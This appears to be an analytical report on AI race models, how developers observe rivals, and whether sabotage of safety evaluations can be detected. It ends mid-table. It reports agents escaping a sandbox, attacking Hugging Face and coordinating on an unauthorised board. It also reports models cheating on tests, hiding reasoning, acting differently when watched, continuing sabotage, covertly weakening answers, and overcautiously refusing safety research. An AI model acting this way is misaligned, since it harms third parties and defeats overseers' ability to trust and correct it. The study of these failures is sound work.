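With the longest delay, stopping at once is better than waiting, so two rational firms can stop together immediately. When the delay falls to 1, each firm does better by racing until it hears that the other has stopped. If both do this, neither stops. Stopping first is also worse than racing forever, so in every equilibrium both firms race until disaster. When the delay falls to 0.33, stopping first becomes better than racing forever, because a rational rival would probably hear about it in time to stop too. The firms can then stop one after the other.

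Faster news therefore rules out joint stopping before it makes stopping in sequence possible. At these odds, joint stopping fails once ω rises above 0.43 (an average delay of 2.3 units), but stopping in sequence becomes possible only once ω rises above 1.79 (an average delay of 0.56 units).

Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 10 divides trust into three regions. At low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, rational firms may stop together immediately or race forever, with neither willing to stop first. At high trust, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm could gain by stopping first.

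"High trust" limits the chance that two rational firms race forever, but the limit can be high. It equals the square of the ratio of the odds at which high trust begins to the actual odds. At odds of 0.09 and a delay of 0.33, the limit is 66%, and it would still be 30% if news arrived immediately.

The reversal also matters less than it seems in this example, because it occurs only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. If those beliefs are accurate, at least one firm will almost always be a crazy type, and the race will continue however fast news travels. But if the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the reversal occurs when each firm puts that chance between roughly 34% and 42%, a more believable degree of distrust between competitors. Above that range, faster news never makes racing the only possible outcome.

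### Learning how capable the rival is

Firms may want to know how capable their rivals are, as well as what they are doing. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, publishing every team's capability could raise the risk of disaster. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find that this result depends on the strong assumption that the best-performing team always wins.

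Their model, a preliminary draft, keeps the rest of that race for two developers, including the measure of performance, which is capability minus safety. But a developer whose performance is better by an amount d now wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−md)).

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 5, a 73% chance when m is 10, and near certainty when m is very large.

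Emery and colleagues compare the same three situations as Armstrong and colleagues, in which developers know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They too find that the first is never more dangerous than the other two. But whether it is safer for developers to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on m.

The case of two bitter rivals, who each consider losing as bad as a disaster, shows why. If their capabilities are public and equal, each balances the extra chance of winning against the extra risk by choosing a safety level of 2/m, up to a maximum of 1. When m is 10, each chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Solving the same equations for unequal rivals gives the rest of the table.

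| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster, m = 5 | m = 10 | Better performer always wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 18% | 0% |

Disclosure has two opposing effects on safety, because the developers learn which row they are in. If they are far apart, both know that the laggard has little chance of winning, so the leader can be careful, but if they are close, they cut safety to get ahead.

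As m falls, luck matters more and cutting corners gains less. Public knowledge then lets developers that are far apart quickly become more cautious. With private knowledge, no developer can be sure it is far from its rival, so each keeps taking risks. But a less decisive race also gives reckless laggards more chances to win, and this opposite effect is visible in the bottom row.

In the draft's main simulation, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6, and even then the difference can be small. With the simulation's values, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49% under both public and private knowledge in the limit where the better performer always wins.

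Emery and colleagues conclude from this that developers should hide their performance if they already know that more computing power will produce transformative AI, because a small lead may then be decisive. If many different approaches might work, disclosure is safer. This advice would be hard for a company to apply, since it would have to estimate m before deciding what to publish. Developers in the model also can't choose what to reveal or make agreements based on what they reveal.

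The draft relaxes another of Armstrong's assumptions by letting the loser's carelessness add to the danger. This makes the race riskier whatever the developers know. Laggards tend to be less careful, and every developer gains less from its own caution when another developer's system could cause the disaster anyway. Disclosing capabilities does not remove this incentive to be less careful. If half the risk comes from the loser, two fairly bitter rivals (an enmity of 0.9) who don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose 55% as much safety as they otherwise would, unless they would have chosen the maximum.

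### Why visibility helps in one case and hurts in another

Fudenberg and Koh's two papers seem to disagree about whether fast news of a rival's compliance helps, because firms can respond to it differently in each. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that learns of a breach can speed up again, so fast news limits what the cheat can gain. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that has stopped can't restart, so it couldn't act on news that its rival is still racing. Fast news there is useful mainly to the firm that hasn't stopped, and it can tempt that firm to wait before stopping.

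This suggests that a pause is easier to arrange if either side can reverse it. A developer that stopped first and got no response could resume, having lost some time. Monitoring would also be more useful, because each developer could act on what it learned.

Publishing capabilities looks safer after rivals have agreed to hold back than before. In the pacing model, capability is the total of past development, so a firm that sees its rival's capability can work out whether the rival has kept to the agreed speed. In Emery's model there is no agreed speed, and a developer that sees its rival's capability learns only how close the race is.

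Even then, pacing isn't entirely safe. It lets the developer that is behind catch up, and rivals that know they are evenly matched take the greatest risks if the agreement collapses.

A developer can know a rival's pace and capability without knowing whether the rival has tampered with a safety evaluation. An outside evaluator could eliminate the deployment lag and still unknowingly pass on corrupted test results. Eliminating the lag would not raise the chance of catching a saboteur, which determined whether sharing could last in the earlier sabotage game.

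Undetected sabotage can also undo an agreement that the firms monitor well enough to deter cheating. Suppose two firms pace at a hazard of 0.9 with a lag of 0.3. Neither cheats, because a secret race is worth 0.382 and pacing is worth 0.400. If false-reassurance sabotage then convinces one firm that the hazard is only 0.6, that firm values a secret race at 0.427 and starts one, even though its rival would catch it just as quickly as before. A shorter lag would expose the breach sooner, and a lag below 0.09 would prevent it, but the deceived firm would still be wrong about the hazard.

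## What developers can observe of one another's progress and conduct

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the deployment lag helps determine whether a secret race is worth starting. Real developers set this lag by choosing when to release a model, and rivals have to estimate it from what becomes public in the meantime.

### What a rival can look up

Besides testing a released model, a rival can read its system card, a document in which the developer reports its safety tests. In the card for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that neither of the models covered reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But a system card covers a model the developer has decided to release, so it reveals little about the developer's other models.

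Developers used to publish much more. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, and that in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's capability to the computing power and data used to train it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquired the training data for o3 and o4-mini.

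IFP would like companies to reveal, among other things, how much better their internal models are than their public ones, how they divide computing power between research and customers, and how often a person reviews the work they delegate to AI. American law requires them to publish very little of this. IFP also thinks most leading developers in the United States and China already understand the general techniques. If so, the main thing a developer doesn't know about its rivals is how much progress they have made.

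Insiders and outsiders can disagree even about the overall trend in capabilities. Anthropic's benchmarks suggest that its Mythos models put capabilities on a new, higher trendline, but IFP reports that Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

### Models that rivals heard about before they could test them

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. From the attack, rivals learned something about OpenAI's internal capabilities that they had not learned from its products. OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. It became public because the models attacked other companies' systems, and rivals might never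 have heard of a similar failure that stayed inside OpenAI.

In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Rivals then knew that the model existed and roughly why OpenAI had held it back, but they couldn't test it. A company can also still use a shelved model internally. A developer that shows restraint only by delaying releases lengthens the time between building a model and deploying it, which makes its progress harder for rivals to follow.

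OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October, all written by a model it had not released. Rivals could judge the model's mathematical ability by reading the proofs. They got a more general measure nearly seven weeks later, when OpenAI said its mathematical breakthroughs had begun with a model that scored about 0.76 on a test of how well it predicts text.

These intervals are only lower bounds on the deployment lag, because outsiders don't know when OpenAI's models first had these abilities.

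### OpenAI's perplexity figures

The score of 0.76 comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (a word or part of a word). A model that assigns equal probability to ten tokens and none to the rest has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and lower scores are better. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, and 0.76 corresponds to 2.1.

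Pachocki proposes that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Companies usually guard these measurements closely as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress.

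This disclosure comes closer than most to what the pacing model assumes, because the figures are public and include a model that OpenAI still uses only internally. One other company, Microsoft AI, has responded. It reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too.

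But the score covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although almost three years separated them and OpenAI had developed its reasoning models in between. A rival that watched only this score would have thought OpenAI had made no progress. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed all of that progress.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total uncertainty of 240. A model that splits the passage into 300 tokens scores 0.80, while one that splits it into 250 scores 0.96. This difference of 0.16 is nearly as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and a model at 0.80. Measuring uncertainty per character instead of per token would fix this, but the models' training data would still differ. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI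 Safety Metric* (2026) notes that OpenAI's test data come from its own codebase. A competitor's model may therefore do worse on them simply because the code is unfamiliar.

An agreed limit would also give developers a reason to make their models look weaker. A developer could report the score of an earlier version, or shift its effort to later stages of training, where progress doesn't affect the score. Somebody with inside access would have to check that the reported score belonged to the developer's best model.

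### Measures of automated research

How a developer uses AI in its own research could show that its progress is accelerating before a better model appears. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics such as how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its computing power, and how often AI systems subvert human oversight. Outsiders can estimate some metrics, including the number of researchers, from public sources. The paper suggests that companies report more sensitive figures to governments confidentially, possibly as industry-wide aggregates.

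If there were only two companies, each could work out the other's figure from an aggregate. For example, if they devote an average of 40% of their computing power to research and one devotes 30%, the other must devote 50%. With five companies and the same average, the company at 30% would learn only that the other four average 42.5%. It couldn't tell whether one of them had broken an agreement, or which one, so it couldn't use a trigger strategy aimed at a single rival.

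Developers could also evade these metrics by changing what they count as research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI attributes its faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, but rivals cannot check this judgement.

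### Leavers, leaks and spies

Employees often know whether their company is keeping its promises, and they are one of the few sources on this. A competitor that hires one can learn only about events before that person left, and trade-secret law limits what the recruit can pass on. Companies can also reduce what employees could reveal by telling each of them less.

California's law protects employees who report activities they reasonably believe are catastrophically dangerous or illegal, which may not include breaking a voluntary promise to a competitor. Employees can still warn the public, as an Anthropic researcher did when resigning in September 2026, but rivals may be unable to verify what they say. News from departing employees and leaks arrives at unpredictable times. In the *Racing to Ruin* model, news of a rival's decision to stop also arrives unpredictably, but it is always true.

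Spies could learn about rivals' capabilities and compliance. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to gather more information from Chinese AI companies' executives, research leaders and computer systems, and to help American companies mislead industrial spies. If both countries planted false information, each would have less reason to trust what its spies found, including evidence that the other side was holding back.

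Spies report what they learn to a government, which may not share it with companies. A company that stole the same information would be breaking the law.

### What chips and buildings reveal

A large data centre takes a long time to build, so rivals can see well in advance how much computing power a developer will have. They can't see how the developer uses it. Suppose a developer promises to use 30% of its computing power for research and the rest for customers. If it secretly moves 15 percentage points from customers to research, it increases its research computing by half without adding any chips.

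*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the access needed to monitor training inside AI developers. The draft agreement, written at MIRI, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, because tamper-resistant ways for chips to report their activity still need development.

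Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Anyone who wanted to cheat faster would need many hidden clusters, which would be easier to discover than one.

Developers could use better algorithms to get around such limits, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research. But a few people can work on an idea with far fewer chips than a training run needs, so monitoring computing power would reveal little about whether they were complying with the restrictions.

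### Disclosure laws and audits

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how these apply to models used only internally. Rivals can therefore read a company's safety rules, but cannot tell from them whether the company follows them.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal use. Developers would also periodically send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from internal models. The government could learn within days about an incident that rivals might hear of months later or never. A developer could avoid reporting some incidents by interpreting "critical" narrowly.

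Audits could show whether companies follow their own rules, but Illinois's law won't require audits until 2028. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors. Rivals learn nothing from an audit if the auditor reports only to the company's board.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators in the company. On 15 October, it gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

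Anthropic's employees can talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval to publish its findings.

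OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. The terms below come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

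| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers without safeguards noticing | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to and can withhold information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with access still to be agreed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
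| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

A safety researcher told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, so readers at least know that something is missing. OpenAI said that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

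Embedded evaluators can see both capability and compliance, and those with access to code and logs may also be able to notice tampering with a test. But their current work mostly concerns safety rather than speed, and developers have no agreement on pace for them to check. Because METR can see Anthropic's internal tools, it might be able to tell whether Anthropic is keeping its promise not to use a new model for capabilities research for the first 14 days. Rivals would learn of a breach only when METR published its findings. METR's review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came out on 5 November, at least nine weeks after the report. With a similar delay, rivals would learn of a breach long after the 14 days were over.

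A developer could evade evaluators by keeping sensitive work outside the areas they examine or by giving them more material than they can read. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

A developer may not know everything about its own conduct. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If agents evaded monitoring through such a vulnerability, OpenAI could honestly but wrongly tell a rival that they weren't doing forbidden research.

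Rivals that want a signal they can all see would do better with one evaluator examining several companies. METR tried something like this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), using non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Exercises that far apart could reveal long-term trends but would not catch a secret race quickly.

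### Rivals in one country and rivals in two

Two American companies share a legal system, and IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic rules without new technology. A regulator could demand records from both, and both would risk penalties for lying. The companies can also hire the same evaluators.

No such authority oversees both American and Chinese companies, and all four companies in METR's exercise were American. Scher and colleagues assume the two governments trust each other so little that their draft supports each government's independent efforts to check the other, as well as joint monitoring.

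Comparisons across the border therefore depend heavily on released models, which can mislead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Suppose Chinese public models match American ones six months later. If the American developer releases a model four months after building it, and the Chinese developer releases one after one month, the true gap is 6 + 4 − 1 = 9 months. If the delays are reversed, the gap is only three months. Both racing and trading knowledge depend on how far apart the rivals are.

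Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so American companies can examine those models more closely than each other's closed ones. But published weights don't reveal what a developer is currently training.

The Associated Press reported that Amodei considers a ban on certain obviously dangerous uses the most feasible agreement between the United States and China, tests before release more difficult, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. His ranking fits this difference in visibility, since developers can hand over a finished model for testing, but a speed limit covers internal work that neither country can easily see.

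### The models' assumptions and conditions in November 2026

| Assumption | Where it appears | Present conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each firm always sees the other's capability | Fudenberg and Koh's basic pacing model | Holds only for released models. OpenAI's perplexity scores cover an internal model but leave out later training. |
| Rivals see capability after a fixed lag that both know | Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model with a lag | Each developer chooses its own lag and can change it. Outsiders can estimate only a minimum. |
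| Capability reveals whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace | Both versions of the pacing model | Developers have not agreed on a pace. Perplexity can stay the same while capability rises. |
| News that a rival has stopped is always true | *Racing to Ruin* | A developer can announce a pause immediately, but rivals can't check what it does internally. |
| Both rivals see the same alarm | The public monitoring example | Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators different access. METR's exercise with four companies comes closest, but it is infrequent. |
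| The leader can see whether the laggard is doing research | Stafford and Trager's basic bargain | Hiring and chip purchases offer clues about large projects, but not about one forbidden line of research in a busy company. |
| Developers know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery and colleagues | Developers know their own internal models and their rivals' released ones, which is between the second and third cases. |
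| States notice a bid for dominance in time to stop it | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Large data centres are visible. Better algorithms and the automation of research are much harder to see. |

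## Whether sabotage of an evaluation would be detected and traced

In the sabotage game described earlier, two developers can keep sharing safety findings only if q, the chance of catching a breach in a given round, is high enough compared with f, the chance of a false alarm. Nobody has measured q or f for AI companies, so the evidence is indirect. A false alarm occurs when a victim blames its rival for an innocent fault. If half of all rounds contain a noticeable innocent fault and the victim blames its rival for one in ten of them, f is 0.05. Innocent faults are common in AI evaluations, so f depends heavily on how readily the victim blames its rival.

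### No confirmed case

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of one AI developer sabotaging another's safety evaluation. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the public would be to hear about an attempt. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that some developer has tried it at 20%. If the public would hear about nine attempts in ten, the absence of confirmed cases should lower that estimate to about 2%. If the public would hear about only one in ten, the estimate should fall to about 18%.

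The closest known case is a restriction that Anthropic built into Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic wanted to stop competitors from using the model to build rival systems, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) lists the possible methods, including rewriting the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic.

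Anthropic's restriction was aimed at model building, not safety testing, but critics quoted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* feared it would prevent academics from benchmarking the model. Anthropic apologised and switched to visible restrictions within about two days.

This case reveals little about q, because Anthropic had described the restriction in the model's 319-page system card. Although Infobae said in November that users noticed their work being obstructed, Goldman, writing the day after the release, traces the outcry to a paragraph in that card. Without that paragraph, users might have taken much longer to work out what was happening.

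The November dispute is better evidence about f. Users accused Claude of sabotaging their long machine-learning projects. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained it to do so and blamed excessive caution. During a long task, Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself and keeps following them after they have stopped being useful. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions on open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty.

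Arbus's explanation is plausible, since Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own work and in Opus 5.5, which lacks the latest training changes. But those changes were meant to limit some abilities that could speed up AI development. A user who sees Claude abandon an experiment can't easily tell whether a fault or a deliberate limit caused it.

### Intrusions by developers' own agents

AI developers' agents entered outside systems several times in 2026. None of these incidents was sabotage by a company. OpenAI described what its models did to Hugging Face as an unintended by-product of trying to solve a cybersecurity evaluation. The incidents still give some idea of how long it takes to notice an intrusion and find out who was responsible. In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date of discovery.

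| Event | Discovery | Attribution | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | By 16 July | OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Entry to the Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | By 10 September | OpenAI's agents | To the Australian government, 10 September |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models, from April | By 30 July | Anthropic's own models | Anthropic, 30 July |
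| Breach by Google's agents, May | By about 19 September | Google's own agents | Confirmation about 19 September |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days after it began. The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident after 12 weeks, and the other two incidents took between three and five months to become public. Hugging Face also had a lot of evidence. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days.

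OpenAI was slower to understand what was happening on its own network. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents first successfully attacked an internal software server on 26 May. OpenAI revoked their stolen credentials only after they overloaded the server and caused an outage on 4 July. A week later, agents escaped through a different flaw in the same server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they had been coordinating on an unauthorised message board.

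Attribution was partly accidental. After its internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. A company that had ordered the attack would not have made that request. In all four incidents, the developer responsible had the best records and had not intended harm, so these cases probably overstate the chance of tracing deliberate sabotage.

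A correct attribution can still produce a false alarm. Suppose Hugging Face had been a rival developer that had promised to retaliate against sabotage. It could have traced the attack to OpenAI and retaliated, even though the attack was an accident and OpenAI had not broken its word. Such accidents may become more common as agents become more capable, which would raise f unless victims can establish intent as well as origin.

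A third party may also be responsible for the mistake. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's incidents, a misconfigured outside evaluation environment gave the model internet access. If the company running that environment had also worked for one of Anthropic's rivals, an ordinary configuration error could have looked suspicious.

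### The cases nobody has found

Known incidents can't be used to estimate q, because they include only the intrusions that somebody discovered. Four known cases suggest a total of about eight if investigators find half of all such intrusions, and about 40 if they find a tenth, but the cases don't show which rate is correct. Recent intrusions are also likely to be missing, since a September breach that took as long to surface as Google's did would not be public by early December.

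Sabotage of calculations can stay hidden for many years. The malware *fast16*, which dates from 2005, tampered with the results of high-precision calculation programs. Nobody documented it publicly until April 2026, when researchers at the security company SentinelOne described it (The Hacker News, 2026).

The Fast16 malware resembles sabotage of an evaluation more closely than any of the 2026 intrusions, because the attacker wanted the victim to trust a false number. According to Security Boulevard's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* (2026), it introduced small, systematic errors instead of visible failures. It could also spread across a network, so a victim who repeated the calculation on a second machine would get the same wrong answer. SentinelOne could identify only three engineering and simulation packages as potential targets.

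This case shows that an attack can go 21 years without a public report, though the victims may have found the software privately. One old case can't show how often such attacks succeed.

### Why a false score is hard to notice

An intruder may leave behind stolen credentials, strange network connections and unfamiliar files, but someone who changes a scoring rule may alter only one line of code.

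Scores also vary by chance. Suppose a model can do 20% of the tasks of a certain kind. On a test of 400 such tasks, it will score between about 16% and 24% in 19 runs out of 20. Sabotage that lowers its score by three percentage points will usually leave the score within that range. If the developer's threshold for stronger safeguards is 19%, that sabotage could keep the developer from adding them.

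Sabotage is also hard to detect because models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-6 Astra could evade oversight, the model began to recognise when it was being watched and altered its explanations. If a new version looks safer than the last, the developer may have improved it, a rival may have tampered with the test, or the model may have become better at recognising tests.

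Models also cheat without a rival's involvement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave five of them cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched the internet for answers, while others probed the evaluation software. Successful, undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, as false-alarm sabotage would.

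The Institute could not rely on the models to explain what had happened. They described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half the cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning in 87% of the runs where it cheated. The Institute's automated monitor may also have missed some cheating. In one run, staff had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve, and the model set off a security alert when it tried to reach the Institute's own infrastructure. An investigator who saw only the alert might have suspected an outside attacker.

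A developer can't use the same baseline cheating rate for every model. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 test scenarios. A developer that switches models may therefore see its results change sharply even if no rival has interfered.

Trained human auditors fully identified only 17% of the sabotages they encountered and distinguished sabotaged from honest research little better than chance, according to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026).

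Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result when they looked for sabotage in models instead of in research. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company, and a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. But this is a very small sample. An audit that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in 20, and one that flagged 78% of harmless models would clear both equally often. A rival would also try to conceal its sabotage, which these models were not trained to do.

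### The UK AI Security Institute's research-sabotage tests

Developers increasingly use AI models to help with safety research, including the design and scoring of evaluations. A model could deliberately do that work badly to protect itself or its successors. The Institute has tested for this twice.

The first test, reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), examined Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and worked on changing, improving or monitoring another model. Its task might be to write training data, summarise experiments or choose a system for monitoring users' conversations. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 simulated the user and the results of any software the assistant ran.

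The researchers varied the purpose of the work, the type of task, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether it was changing itself or another model. For example, the assistant had to reduce a model's tendency to preserve itself in some scenarios and improve a model's mathematics in others.

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of the records. People reviewed some of the flagged records and judged every one they reviewed a false alarm. In most of these, the assistant had made a second-best choice for a sensible reason. This is direct evidence that a detector can produce false alarms. It doesn't show how much real sabotage the grader would catch, because the researchers had no confirmed examples to test it on.

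Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, and sometimes argued that self-preservation could be valid or that people should approve changes to a model's training. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less. Refusals also happened in ordinary work at the Institute. Sonnet 4.5 once declined to format text describing the test scenarios because the research involved deception.

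An open refusal is easier to notice than bad work, but it can still distort an evaluation. If a model refuses mostly when the task concerns dangerous behaviour, the remaining results will underrepresent that behaviour.

In April 2026, the Institute published a second test of four Claude models: Mythos Preview, an early version of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues again found no model that started sabotage on its own. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, though all four sometimes completed only part of a task.

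The researchers also placed each model in the middle of a project whose earlier steps had begun to undermine the research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued, its private reasoning usually did not match what it told the user. The models rarely recognised that someone else had written the earlier steps.

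These results are mildly reassuring about models that start an honest project, but less so about models that take over a corrupted one. They also have a familiar weakness, because the models sometimes said they might be in a test. In the first test, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36% of cases when it could reason before answering, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17%. Opus 4.7 made such remarks unusually often in the second test, which makes its perfect score harder to interpret. A model might also sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

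### When a rival's model runs or grades the test

Many evaluations already depend on a competitor's model. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 ran the Institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-5, and Claude models conducted and scored many of Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models in 2025. If OpenAI used Claude to grade its own safety tests, it would rely partly on Anthropic's technology to judge its models.

The Institute's tests suggest that current models seldom sabotage safety research on their own initiative, but they don't cover a company that secretly alters its model to give certain customers worse answers. Fable 5's hidden restriction showed that a developer can weaken answers on chosen subjects without alerting the user. A malicious version of that restriction could make the model mark dangerous behaviour as harmless whenever a request looked like part of a rival's safety test.

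An ordinary software update could have an effect similar to sabotage, as could a cautious grading model that refuses to read the most dangerous material. In each case, the developer would see a change in scores that didn't match any change in its own model.

A developer can check a grader by mixing in examples whose correct grades the developer already knows. Suppose an honest grader misses 5% of dangerous examples and a corrupted one misses 15%. If the developer plants 50 dangerous examples and raises an alarm after six or more misses, it will catch the corrupted grader about 78% of the time and wrongly suspect the honest one about 4% of the time. This works only if the grader can't recognise the planted examples. Even then, the developer would learn only that the grader had become less accurate, not whether its maker had intended that.

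### Replication, outside evaluators and varied tools

Developers can raise q by having two teams run the same test and compare scores. Suppose again that the model succeeds at 20% of tasks and a saboteur lowers one team's score by three points. The teams investigate when their scores differ by more than chance would usually explain. The last column covers honest teams whose software differs enough to shift one score by three points.

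| Tasks per team | Chance of catching the sabotage (q) | False alarms with identical software (f) | False alarms with different software (f) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
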